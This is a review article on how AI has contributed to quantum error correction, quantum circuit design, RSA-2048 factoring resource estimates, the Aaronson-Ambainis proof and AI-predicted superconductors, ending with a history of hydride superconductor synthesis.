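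A decoder can also keep up with the incoming checks but still deliver each answer late. Some logical gates have to wait for that answer, which can take AlphaQubit 2 up to 500 microseconds. The leading estimate for factoring on a superconducting machine assumes the whole control system reacts within 10 microseconds.

Other groups are working directly on speed. *Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) argues that most neural decoders are designed for accuracy, with too little attention to speed. *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) describes a network that decodes separate stretches of time independently, so that many chips can share the work. AlphaQubit can't divide the work this way because it makes a single overall prediction. In *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (2026), a neural decoder ran in real time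 on a programmable chip connected to a quantum processor. It was as accurate as an ordinary matching decoder, but the code had a distance of only 3.

### Codes that hold more logical qubits

A surface-code grid holds one logical qubit, however large it is. Other codes pack many logical qubits into one block but require connections between distant physical qubits. Researchers describe a code by its number of physical data qubits (n), number of logical qubits (k) and distance (d). A common score is kd²/n, which is 1 for the surface code because it uses d² data qubits to hold one logical qubit. A published code with n = 144, k = 12 and d = 12 scores 12, so it needs a twelfth as many data qubits as surface codes would need to hold 12 logical qubits at the same distance.

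*Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution* (Liu and Marquardt, 2026) describes a search in which a language model writes programs that construct codes, and the search keeps and modifies the best of them. It covered codes with fewer than 600 data qubits and found some that beat published codes of the same family in some size ranges. With the same number of steps, the best language model outperformed every run of random mutation and hill climbing.

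When Liu and Marquardt optimised the error rate of a simulated circuit instead of the textbook score, kd²/n, they usually got codes with lower error rates, often with smaller distances. Maximising kd²/n can therefore favour a code that works less well in a machine.

In *OmniQEC*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) had their system evaluate each code together with its circuit and decoder, under a limit on total physical qubits. Its codes outperformed the 72, 12, 6 and 144, 12, 12 codes at limits of 98 and 240 qubits. These gains are useful, but people made the large step from the surface code to codes of this kind, and people designed both the benchmark codes and the families that the programs searched.

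It is also unclear how much the elaborate search procedures contribute. *Researcher-in-the-Loop Evolutionary Discovery of Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Code Families* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with language models, to codes that use entanglement prepared in advance. The paper cites a finding from another branch of mathematics that simply sampling many answers from a model can match evolutionary search. In that work, the expert knowledge that people had put into the problem statement mattered most.

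### Circuits with fewer expensive gates

An error-corrected quantum computer performs most gates with few extra resources. The main exceptions are the T gate and the Toffoli gate, which consume specially prepared quantum states. Designers therefore judge a circuit by how many logical qubits and how many T or Toffoli gates it uses, and often multiply the two numbers to get a single measure.

In 2024 Google DeepMind presented AlphaTensor-Quantum, a system trained by reinforcement learning to rewrite circuits with fewer T gates. For multiplication in finite fields, it found a method similar to Anatoly Karatsuba's 1960 method for ordinary numbers. Newer searches use general-purpose language models with no special training. These searches need a fast way to reject circuits that do not work, and *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar,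 Rubin and colleagues, 2026) explains when there is such a way.

An ordinary computer cannot feasibly check an arbitrary quantum circuit with more than roughly 40 qubits. But the most resource-intensive parts of many algorithms only do arithmetic or look up numbers in tables. Given a definite string of 0s and 1s, such a circuit never creates a superposition, so an ordinary computer can simulate it gate by gate. If the circuit gives the right output and phase for nearly all strings, it is also accurate on a superposition of them. A circuit that passes 10,240 random tests without a failure almost certainly fails on fewer than 1 percent of inputs.

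A public competition used this kind of test on a circuit for attacking the digital signatures of Bitcoin and Ethereum. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a hundred participants using AI agents reduced the product of the circuit's qubit and Toffoli gate counts from 10.75 billion to 1.50 billion by late July. That is an 86 percent reduction, but the starting circuit was far from the best reported, because Google had already announced a figure of 2.99 billion for a circuit it kept secret.

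Even the comparison with Google's circuit needs adjusting, because the competition supplied one input as ordinary data, which makes the task easier. Long and colleagues built a version that a full attack could use and estimated its resource use at 1.96 billion after allowing for occasional failures. A fair estimate of the gain is therefore about a third. People chose directions and combined ideas throughout, so they share the credit with the AI.

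A search for circuits that do create superpositions can use mathematical proof instead of tests. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) wrote exact specifications in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Teams of Gemini 4 agents then had to supply a program, its cost and proofs that both were correct. A separate checker confirmed that the agents had not altered the specification to make the task easier. The researchers gave the agents general instructions to reduce the cost, but no ideas for particular problems.

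| Calculation | Earlier cost (qubits × T gates) | Cost of the AI-found program | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine of a 25-bit number | More than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | More than 290 times |
| Energy lost by a particle in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Motion of electrons and nuclei in a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energy levels of the enzyme cytochrome P450 | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

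The arcsine is only a subroutine. If it used a tenth of a program's computing resources, removing it entirely would reduce the program's total by a factor of only about 1.1. The other three rows are for scientific calculations that people might want to run.

The agents' program reduces the number of steps in the fusion simulation by a factor of 12.8, although each step needs 1.42 times as many T gates. The number of steps depends on the greatest interaction strength that any state of the qubits could represent, including impossible states with many electrons at one point. The program switches to a grid of positions, where the Pauli principle allows at most two electrons at each point, and then uses interference to stop the impossible states from raising that maximum.

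Most of the saving is in running time. The number of logical qubits required falls by 23 percent, from 5,650 to 4,338, so the fusion calculation still needs a very large machine.

### How many qubits it takes to break RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a widely used encryption scheme that an attacker can break by factoring a 2,048-bit number. Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm for factoring in 1994, and researchers have estimated the qubits and time it needs so often that it has become the standard benchmark. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that 20 million physical qubits could factor such a number in eight hours. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, with a longer running time of under a week.

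Both estimates assume a flat grid of superconducting qubits with an error rate of 0.1 percent, so the twentyfold reduction came from design improvements made by people. Ekerå and Johan Håstad had shortened the register that holds the algorithm's input, and Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher had replaced arithmetic on huge numbers with arithmetic on their remainders after division by many small primes. Gidney combined these ideas with more compact error correction.

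The much lower figures published in 2026 rely on different hardware. The Pinnacle design, from February, needs just under 100,000 superconducting qubits and about a month, but many of its qubits must connect to ten others, some of them far away. Google's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that such a device may be harder to build than a larger one with simpler wiring. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, using superconducting circuits that hardly ever flip between 0 and 1, so mainly one kind of error needs correcting. AI is not known to have contributed to either reduction.

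*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest qubit count. Lasers can move neutral atoms next to one another, so distant connections are easier to make than on a chip. One of the paper's codes holds 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 data qubits with a distance of up to 24, for a kd²/n of up to about 160. Including the other parts of the machine, breaking RSA-2048 would take 11,033 or 13,255 atoms, depending on the design.

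These small machines would be slow. In the 13,255-atom version, a Toffoli gate takes about 130 rounds of checks, or 0.13 seconds if a round lasts a millisecond. Gidney's circuit has 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, so the calculation would take about 27 years. Cain and colleagues estimate that 102,000 atoms working in parallel could finish in 97 days, but they call that estimate preliminary.

The team told TIME that AI was "instrumental" in this work (Ostrovsky, 2026, *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'*). Robert Huang, a co-author of the team's paper, said that its key algorithms at first performed about 1,000 times worse. OpenEvolve, an open-source tool that uses language models to evolve programs, then tried thousands of ideas. Huang thinks the team would have tried a few and given up without it.

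This is the most direct testimony that AI made a reduction possible, though it comes from the founders of a company that plans to build such machines. Their draft did not mention AI's role in the main results, so outsiders cannot tell which reductions AI found. John Preskill, another author, said that people were still the main drivers of the research. Jeff Thompson, who runs a competing company, objected that it is "very easy" to shrink the computer by assuming better qubits.

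AI's role is better documented in two papers from November 2026, both of which improve Gidney's circuit. That circuit looks up numbers in a separate table for each of about 20,000 small primes, although every table uses the same address. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, let several primes share one lookup. Selecting an entry with a seven-bit address takes 120 Toffoli gates, so sharing a lookup among eight primes reduces the gates needed for this step from 960 to 120. Sharma and Lau developed their circuits with a team of AI agents.

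In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also share lookups among up to 24 primes. They state that GPT-6 Astra generated their main improvements. Measured by the product of logical qubits and Toffoli gates, their best circuit uses 2,433 qubits and 0.98 billion gates. The best version of Gidney's circuit by the same measure uses 1,691 qubits and 4.71 billion gates, so the new product is 70 percent lower. Programs checked the new circuit for every prime.

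| Date | Machine | Physical qubits | Running time | Who found the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Superconducting grid | 20 million | 8 hours | People |
| May 2025 | Superconducting grid | Under 1 million | Under a week | People |
| February 2026 | Superconducting, distant connections | Under 100,000 | About a month | No known AI role |
| March 2026 | Neutral atoms | About 13,000 | About 27 years | People with AI |
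| March 2026 | Neutral atoms in parallel | About 102,000 | 97 days | People with AI |
| October 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days | No known AI role |
| November 2026 | Superconducting grid | 997,192 | 2.66 days | People with AI |

On the superconducting grid, where the assumptions have stayed the same, AI has so far saved time but hardly any qubits. Sharma and Lau's circuit for just under a million qubits takes 2.66 days, compared with 3.10 days for Gidney's circuit under the same timing model. A machine with 3.2 million qubits could finish in 16 hours. The smallest circuit in Li and colleagues' collection has 1,306 logical qubits, 17 fewer than the smallest version of Gidney's.

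One also cannot simply multiply the savings from different papers. Li and colleagues' circuit needs 2,433 logical qubits, but the neutral-atom memory holds only 1,480. When Sharma and Lau tested their own smaller circuits on the two atomic designs, the best time fell from 109.5 to 91.7 years on the smaller machine but rose from 25.4 to 29.3 years on the larger one.

### What the Aaronson–Ambainis proof rules out

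More efficient circuits help only with problems that have a good quantum algorithm. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled a question about which problems can have such an algorithm. Scott Aaronson had raised the question in 2008 and developed it with Andris Ambainis, and the best general result had barely improved since 2007.

Aaronson and Ambainis asked whether a quantum algorithm could gain an advantage similar to that of Shor's algorithm on typical inputs, which have no special structure. The advantage is measured in queries, the number of times an algorithm reads its input. A quantum algorithm can query many positions in superposition. Shor's algorithm gains its enormous advantage because its input repeats with a hidden period, which is true of only a tiny fraction of all possible inputs.

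They reduced this to a statement about polynomials. If a quantum algorithm makes T queries, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2T and values between 0 and 1. The conjecture was that if such a polynomial has low degree and varies appreciably, it has an influential bit, meaning that flipping the bit often changes the value noticeably. The average of a million bits has degree 1 and no influential bit, but it is nearly always close to one half, so it hardly varies. A majority vote of a million bits varies a great deal and has no influential bit, but its degree is very high.

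In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, Turturean (2026) proves that every polynomial of degree d and variance v has a bit with influence at least (v/d)⁷. A bit's influence is the average squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips. Earlier bounds for general polynomials shrank exponentially as the degree rose.

The proof uses certificates. A certificate for an input is a set of its bits that is enough to determine a yes-or-no answer. The proof shows that if every input has a small certificate, some bit must be influential. For example, if half of all inputs give yes and every input has a certificate of at most ten bits, there is a bit that, when flipped, changes the answer on at least 1 percent of inputs. The full argument turns the polynomial into a yes-or-no function by checking whether its value exceeds a threshold. It also gives the bits fractional weights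 and uses an existing bound on the total weight for low-degree polynomials.

An ordinary computer can then imitate the quantum algorithm. It reads the most influential bit, puts its value into the polynomial, and repeats until the polynomial is nearly constant. On all but a fraction δ of inputs, this estimates the quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes to within ε, using at most (4T)⁸ε⁻¹⁴δ⁻⁸ queries. For T = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about 7 × 10³⁴, which is too large for practical use. The result matters because doubling T multiplies the limit by 256, however large T is, whereas an exponential limit would grow by a larger factor with each doubling.

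AI models produced the mathematics, while David Turturean, of the company Physical Superintelligence, chose the problem and built the system. In it, copies of an unreleased Anthropic model proposed, combined and tested ideas. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports that the system found the complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The proof assistant Lean checked it. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) soon gave another proof.

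Comparing three days with eighteen years exaggerates the time the AI system saved. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) trace the bound on certificates, the only step that uses the polynomial's low degree, to a 2026 paper by two other researchers. People therefore had little time to use this bound before the AI system did.

The theorem implies that designers of quantum algorithms will not find exponential savings in queries for yes-or-no questions about typical, unstructured inputs. Large savings are still possible when the input has special structure, as in factoring, or when the task is to find something instead of answering yes or no. Blanc and colleagues cite a search problem with an exponential quantum advantage even on random data.

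The theorem also does not limit computing time. A simulation of a molecule starts with the positions of the atoms and the forces between them, and the hard part is calculating what the electrons do. A quantum computer could still do that far faster than an ordinary one.

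## AI-predicted superconductors made and measured in the laboratory

An ordinary computer can test many quantum circuits and error-correcting codes quickly, but a predicted superconductor is harder to check because somebody has to make it and cool it. Three teams have made and cooled compounds that AI helped to choose, and have reported ten new superconductors, all with critical temperatures below 7 K.

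### How the teams chose what to make

SuperC, an international consortium led from Aalto University in Finland, began with LaRu3Si2, a known superconductor with a critical temperature of about 7.8 K. Its ruthenium atoms form a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that meet at their corners. Some electrons in such a lattice have nearly the same energy whatever their momentum, so the metal has many electron states in a narrow energy range. If that range lies near the Fermi level, the electrons pair more easily.

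Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Superconductivity in LaRu3Si2*, tried every combination of elements up to bismuth in this structure. They kept 3,063 non-magnetic metals within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull and calculated how strongly the electrons in each one couple to its vibrations. The computed critical temperature was above 1 K for 428 of them and above 5 K for 58, and the highest was 15 K. Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* credits machine learning with narrowing the combinations of elements. But the team ran the slow electron–phonon calculation on all 3,063 compounds without first using a surrogate model to pick out the best ones, so AI can only have saved work at the earlier, faster stages.

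The consortium's experimenters made YRu3B2, a compound on this list with a computed critical temperature of 6.8 K. They also made LuRu3B2, which the screen had discarded because it seemed dynamically unstable. It nevertheless formed in the expected structure, and its critical temperature is slightly higher than that of YRu3B2. Discarding crystals that seem unstable can therefore exclude real superconductors.

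Gibson and colleagues had 741 candidates from their BEE-NET screen, far more than they could make, so they looked for a fairly high predicted critical temperature, a low energy above the hull, and a parent compound already known to be a conventional superconductor. This led them to Be2Nb3. Replacing niobium with hafnium at one of its two kinds of site gives Be2Hf2Nb, and doing so at the other gives Be2HfNb2.

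The third system, ElementsClaw, did more of the selection itself. Chang (2026), in *Can Alibaba’s AI transform superconducting materials discovery?*, reports that Alibaba's Damo Academy calls it the industry's first AI agent for discovering superconductors. Li, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery*, describe how an atomic model, a language model and human experts divide the work:

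- The atomic model has a billion parameters and learned from 125 million crystals and molecules. The team trained separate versions of it to predict critical temperatures, estimate stability, propose crystal structures, and sort superconductors from other materials.
- The language model decides which of these tools to run. It also reads papers to find out whether anyone has tested a compound, how to make it and whether it is toxic.
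- People set the goals and many of the filters, checked the language model's reading of the literature, chose among the final candidates, and made and measured the samples.

The first search covered about 72,000 crystals from two databases, and the atomic model predicted a critical temperature above 4 K for 1,524 of them. According to the literature, 158 of these superconduct and 385 do not. The team trained the classifier on these 543 compounds, and it then picked 314 of the remaining 981. A user asked which element scored best in combination with zirconium, which was common among the promising candidates. The answer was rhenium, based on two compounds. Filters for toxicity, stability and ease of synthesis then cut the 314 to 53, and the user asked for the best of those containing zirconium or rhenium.

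The team made two compounds from this search, Hf21Re25 and Zr2VRe3. It made three more from structures the atomic model generated for mixtures of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium. A sixth, Zr4VRe7, was already in Google DeepMind's GNoME collection, but ElementsClaw predicted a different crystal structure with lower energy, which X-ray measurements confirmed.

The team ran its largest search only after these experiments. The search covered 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of GPU time and left 68,000 candidates. The team made one of them, Zr3ScRe8, which has the same rhenium framework as compounds that had already worked. Laboratories have therefore hardly begun to test these predictions. Li, Rong and colleagues compare the 68,000 candidates with about 2,000 ordered crystals in the SuperCon database, but those crystals are measured superconductors.

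### Making the samples and showing that they superconduct

All three teams used arc melting, in which an electric arc melts the elements together under argon. It takes minutes but does not suit every compound. Gibson and colleagues used beryllium, which evaporates at the temperatures needed to melt their other metals, so they started with at least five times the required amount and remelted each sample until its beryllium content was within a few milligrams of the target.

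A drop in electrical resistance is weak evidence by itself that a predicted material superconducts, because a thin connected path of a superconducting impurity can carry all the current. Magnetic measurements are better because they show how much of the sample keeps out a magnetic field. Heat capacity measurements are better still, because heat capacity jumps clearly at the critical temperature only if much of the material becomes superconducting.

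In *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2*, Albu Mustaf, K. P. and colleagues (2026) measured the magnetic response, heat capacity and resistance of both compounds. The magnetic field was excluded from nearly 100 percent of the YRu3B2 sample and 90 percent of the LuRu3B2 sample. The heat capacity jumped at 0.81 K in YRu3B2 and 0.95 K in LuRu3B2, and the resistance reached zero at almost the same temperatures. These results leave little doubt that both compounds are superconductors.

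The evidence for the beryllium compounds is weaker. Gibson and colleagues relied on resistance measurements and X-ray data on the structure. The resistance of Be2HfNb2 has its main drop at 4.24 K, but it also dips near 9 K, where pure niobium becomes superconducting, so a little unreacted niobium probably remained in the sample. The main drop is far enough from 9 K to have another cause, but resistance measurements cannot show how much of the sample is superconducting.

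Li, Rong and colleagues measured the magnetic response of all their samples. After correcting for the samples' shapes, they found that the six they count as superconductors excluded the magnetic field from 94, 92, 57, 24, 24 and 3 percent of their volume. They count Zr2VRe3 as a failure because its figure was 1 percent or less, and they attribute that small signal to an impurity. The 3 percent sample may have been measured just below its critical temperature, which would also give a low value, but the evidence that it is a superconductor is much weaker than for the two samples above 90 percent.

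### Predicted and measured critical temperatures

The table gives the first prediction for each compound and, where the team made one, a more careful recalculation. ElementsClaw accepted the generated structures only if their predicted critical temperatures were above 4 K.

| Compound | Campaign | First prediction | Recalculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YRu3B2 | SuperC | 6.8 K | 1.88 K | 0.81 K |
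| LuRu3B2 | SuperC | Discarded as unstable | 3.27 K | 0.95 K |
| Be2Hf2Nb | BEE-NET | 14.9 K | 9.3 K | 3.18 K |
| Be2HfNb2 | BEE-NET | 7.5 K | 5.1 K | 4.24 K |
| Zr3ScRe8 | ElementsClaw | Above 9 K | – | 6.5 K |
| HfZrRe4 | ElementsClaw | Above 4 K | – | 5.9 K |
| HfZr3Re8 | ElementsClaw | Above 4 K | – | 5.9 K |
| Hf3ZrRe8 | ElementsClaw | Above 4 K | – | 5.7 K |
| Zr4VRe7 | ElementsClaw | Not given | – | 3.5 K |
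| Hf21Re25 | ElementsClaw | 6.91 K | – | 2.5 K |
| Zr2VRe3 | ElementsClaw | 11.07 K | – | Not a bulk superconductor |

Albu Mustaf and colleagues report two sets of recalculated values for the kagome compounds. Their introduction gives 3.37 K for YRu3B2 and 1.88 K for LuRu3B2, but their detailed results give 1.88 K for YRu3B2 and 3.27 K for LuRu3B2. The table follows the detailed results because they assign the higher value to LuRu3B2, which has the stronger calculated coupling (λ = 0.561, compared with 0.477 for YRu3B2).

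Every compound with a specific prediction fell short of it, usually by a factor of two or more. One reason is the assumed repulsion between electrons, μ*. Albu Mustaf and colleagues used a μ* of 0.10, but to reproduce the measurements they would have needed about 0.14 for the yttrium compound and 0.17 for the lutetium one. Raising μ* from 0.10 to 0.14 cuts the critical temperature given by McMillan's formula by 54 percent when the coupling strength, λ, is 0.477, but by only 9 percent when λ is 2. The large errors for these weak superconductors therefore don't imply equally large ones for a strongly coupled material.

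Gibson and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by setting μ* to 0.21, the value that gives the right critical temperature for the parent compound. This and a finer calculation lowered both predictions, but not enough. Part of the remaining error may come from disorder. X-rays showed that the hafnium in Be2Hf2Nb was spread over both kinds of site, but the calculation had placed it on only one. The team then modelled several disordered arrangements, and the lowest critical temperature among the stable ones was 4.2 K, still above the measured 3.18 K.

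Choosing the compounds with the highest predicted critical temperatures also favors overestimates, even if the model's errors are random. The 66 known superconductors that ElementsClaw recovered from the literature show this pattern. The prediction is higher than the measured value for 50 of them, including all 16 with predictions above 12 K. The highest prediction was 33.8 K, for a form of molybdenum nitride with a measured critical temperature of 5 K.

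The predictions are also unreliable for ranking similar compounds. Be2Hf2Nb's predicted critical temperature was twice that of Be2HfNb2, but its measured temperature was lower. Zr2VRe3 had the highest stated prediction of any compound the ElementsClaw team made, and it failed.

### How many attempts failed

Of the three teams, only Li, Rong and colleagues report a failed prediction. Six of the seven compounds they expected to superconduct did so. They also tried to make HfZrRe, which the atomic model had classed as unstable, and it separated into several phases as predicted. The count of seven may omit an attempt to make Zr21Re25. Their supplement lists it among the compounds selected for synthesis, but the main text says they chose Hf21Re25 because Zr21Re25 was known to be difficult to make.

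The team blames Zr2VRe3's failure to superconduct on magnetic vanadium atoms, which can break electron pairs, an effect the training calculations left out. But Zr4VRe7 also contains vanadium and does superconduct, so this can't be the whole explanation. The failure also counts against the classifier, which gave Zr2VRe3 a 98.6 percent chance of being a superconductor. The team had trained it on experimental results to catch what calculations miss. Its near-perfect test scores offer little reassurance, because the test set contained 155 of the only 158 known superconductors the team had for training and testing combined.

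SuperC and Gibson et al. each report two successes and mention no other attempts. Either team may have tried other compounds that failed, so their hit rates are unknown.

The hit rate is lower among compounds already tested in the literature. ElementsClaw predicted a critical temperature above 4 K for 543 of them, and 158 (29 percent) were superconductors. The share rose from 16 percent for the lowest of these predictions to 72 percent for those above 15 K, so the model helps identify superconductors, even though the temperatures it predicts are too high. The true rates may be lower, because scientists publish fewer of their failures and had already judged these compounds worth testing.

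Many predicted compounds fail at synthesis, before anyone can cool them to test for superconductivity. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports every result from attempts to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. Several members of this University of Florida group had also worked on the beryllium compounds. Eight of the 34 formed in the predicted structure or another ordered one, and three of those eight had never been reported in any form. Ten others formed a version in which two or more elements seemed to share sites that were separate in the predicted structure, and eleven separated into several phases.

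Three of the 34 targets also had a predicted critical temperature above 2 K. Only one of these, ScCrC2, formed, and chemists had made it before.

The databases often disagree. Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one, 14 are stable according to one database and unstable according to another. But Di Gianluca and colleagues found that three simple checks would have helped in choosing targets. Eleven targets lay below the hull in one large database, had stable vibrations and had a low predicted chance of disorder. Eight of those formed, and none of the other 23 did. The team found this rule after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new compounds. If it holds up, laboratories could about triple their success rate without any new DFT calculations.

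### Whether people would have found the same compounds

None of the three campaigns had a comparison group. To measure what AI contributed, a laboratory could mix a list of targets from experienced chemists with one from the AI system, make and test every compound without knowing which list it came from, and then compare the two lists' hit rates. Without such a test, a successful prediction shows that the method can work, but not that it works better than a chemist's judgement.

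The chemists might have done well, because all the targets were close to known superconductors. LaRu3Si2 has several superconducting relatives, including YRu3Si2 and LaIr3Ga2. The beryllium compounds are a known superconductor with some of its niobium replaced. HfZrRe4, HfZr3Re8 and Hf3ZrRe8 contain two rhenium atoms for each atom of hafnium or zirconium, as do the known superconductors HfRe2 and ZrRe2, so a chemist could have arrived at them by mixing those two compounds.

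Staying close to known chemistry can work well. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a group that searched a single well-understood family of compounds and made 15 of the 16 it attempted. Another group looked for sulphides and selenides in combinations of elements with no known three-element compounds, and none of its 15 attempts worked. These figures concern synthesis, not superconductivity, but they suggest that the choice of family can matter more than search speed.

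The argument for AI is that it could do this across many families at once. In Aalto University's account, SuperC's leader, Päivi Törmä, says that researchers have identified over 7,000 superconductors, mostly by luck, and that theory has predicted only about 20. By that count, ten new ones in just over a year is a marked increase. Törmä expects machine learning to extend the search to billions of materials. At ElementsClaw's speed, a billion crystals would take about 12,000 hours of GPU time, which many companies could afford. Even if a laboratory made only one in a million of them, it would have to prepare 1,000 samples.

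### From 6 K to room temperature

Superconductors with critical temperatures of a few kelvin are common. Nearly a fifth of the compounds that Gibson and colleagues used to test BEE-NET have a computed critical temperature above 5 K, so a model that sorts metals reasonably well will find many of them. Room-temperature superconductors are extremely rare, if they exist at all, so a model with the same accuracy would find far fewer.

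In tests against DFT, one version of BEE-NET found 63 percent of the compounds with critical temperatures above 5 K and correctly rejected 99.4 percent of the rest. Because such compounds were common in the test set, 96 percent of its selections were correct. If only one compound in a million had the desired property, a filter with the same error rates would select about 9,500 compounds for each good one. A laboratory that tests 50 samples a year would need nearly two centuries to test them all. More accurate calculations could shorten the list, but they would have to be very reliable for the kind of material that the training data lacks.

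BEE-NET predicts only vibrations with energies up to 0.1 eV, equivalent to about 1,160 K, and was trained on materials at ambient pressure. Gibson and colleagues say it is unlikely to be accurate for high-temperature superconductors resembling the hydrides. They think their current method could find a ductile material that superconducts above 30 K, which would already be valuable for magnets.

The rhenium compounds are a poor starting point for a different reason. Their heavy atoms vibrate slowly, which limits the critical temperature. Semenok and colleagues derived a limit for stable metals that implies a compound whose lightest element is zirconium cannot have a critical temperature above about 63 K. Replacing one heavy metal with another may raise the critical temperature slightly, as it did from 5.9 K to 6.5 K with Zr3ScRe8, but it will not bring it close to room temperature (295 K).

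Work from the second half of 2026 has added more candidates than measurements. *Inverse design of superconductors and semiconductors with differentiable foundation models* (2026) presents 45 candidates absent from the databases checked, 33 of them new compositions, but their critical temperatures have only been calculated. Inácio (2026), in *Generating is not discovering*, examined 1,248 crystals from MatterGen, a program that invents new structures, and found none that was both new and stable and had a structural feature linked to unconventional pairing. This is limited evidence, because Inácio worked alone and used an approximate theory. The year's one large advance in measured critical temperature at ambient pressure, the mercury cuprate's 151 K, involved no machine learning.

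Researchers have started to use lessons from failed syntheses in their search programs. *Towards Experimentally Realizable Superconductors with Disorder-Aware Guided Diffusion* (2026), from the Florida group, describes a program that generates candidate crystals, taking into account their critical temperature and tendency to disorder. Experimenters advised on which candidates a laboratory could make by arc melting. This should reduce wasted attempts, but it also steers the search towards ordinary alloys and away from hydrogen compounds, which do not survive an electric arc but are the most promising candidates for conventional superconductivity at room temperature.

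## How long predicted hydride superconductors took to make

The ten superconductors that AI helped to choose are too recent to show how long a predicted material takes to become established. Hydrides are the best historical test of computer search within a known theory, because theorists were predicting them by computer before machine learning became common in the field, and experimenters have since made several dozen. In 2004, Ashcroft extended his 1968 prediction for metallic hydrogen to hydrogen-rich compounds, but Song and colleagues describe progress as slow until structure-search programs gave experimenters specific compounds to try.

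### Hydrogen sulphide: less than a year

Physicists used to think that hydrogen sulphide, H2S, would break up into sulphur and hydrogen under pressure. According to *Clathrate metal superhydrides under high-pressure conditions*, a 2014 search with the CALYPSO program predicted that it would stay intact and superconduct at up to 80 K at 160 GPa. This led Mikhail Eremets's group in Germany to test it. Samples prepared at low temperature superconducted at 30 to 150 K, while those that had warmed to room temperature under pressure did so at 180 to 203 K.

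The group announced superconductivity at 190 K in December 2014, in *Conventional superconductivity at 190 K at high pressures*, and at 203 K in June 2015, in *Conventional superconductivity at 203 K at high pressures*. Samples made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, had lower critical temperatures, as expected if vibrations pair the electrons.

At first nobody knew which compound was superconducting. Another team had predicted in 2014 that H3S would superconduct at about 205 K, and the close match with the measured temperature suggested that some of the H2S had turned into H3S. In 2016, about two years after the predictions, *Mechanism for the Structural Transformation to the Modulated Superconducting Phase* described a later experiment that measured resistance and X-ray diffraction on the same samples, and interpreted the diffraction pattern as mostly H3S with some leftover sulphur.

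The search had led the experimenters to a compound whose critical temperature was less than half of what they went on to measure. They found the better superconductor, a different compound of the same two elements, because they let the sample warm up.

### Lanthanum hydride and calcium hydride

Two groups predicted in 2017 that LaH10 would superconduct at around 280 K under about two million atmospheres. *A Perspective on Conventional High-Temperature Superconductors at High Pressure* (2019) cites reports by Eremets's group of superconductivity at 215 K in August 2018 and at 250 K that December. A group in the United States reported a transition near 260 K at about the same time, so the experimental results came little more than a year after the predictions.

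Other laboratories have since made LaH10, most recently in Britain. In *Synthesis and stability of high-Tc LaH10±δ films at high pressures*, Cross, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used a laser to heat thin lanthanum films on the face of a diamond beside ammonia borane, a solid that releases hydrogen. In their better sample, the resistance began to drop at 247 K and 176 GPa and fell by a factor of more than 10,000. The remaining noise was less than a hundredth of the resistance of a same-sized piece of pure copper at 235 K. A magnetic field of 14 tesla lowered the transition temperature by about 15 K.

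An earlier study using magnetic resonance had suggested that LaH10 loses its hydrogen over about 70 days, but Cross and colleagues' films kept their crystal structure and superconductivity for about 300 days.

Calcium hydride, CaH6, took much longer. Ma's group predicted it in 2012, and Song and colleagues date its experimental verification to a decade later. It superconducts at up to 215 K under a pressure of 172 GPa, close to the prediction. A faster search would not have shortened those ten years, because chemists already knew what they were trying to make.

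### LaSc2H24 and the report of 298 K

In 2024, Ma's group predicted that LaSc2H24 would have a critical temperature of up to 316 K, and in October 2025 they reported making it. They had calculated that it would be stable at pressures as low as 167 GPa, so they first tried below 200 GPa. A few of those samples superconducted at about 250 K, no better than LaH10. About ten more attempts between 200 and 250 GPa failed to improve on this, and the team succeeded only at around 260 GPa.

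Guangtao Liu, a team member, told Physics World that the attempts below 200 GPa took six months. Lanthanum and scandium do not mix well when melted, so the team needed about a year to find a way to combine them in the right ratio, by depositing them as a film. They also had to place three layers and four electrodes by hand in a chamber 10 to 15 micrometres across. Most of the experiments failed, and the team damaged at least 70 pairs of diamonds.

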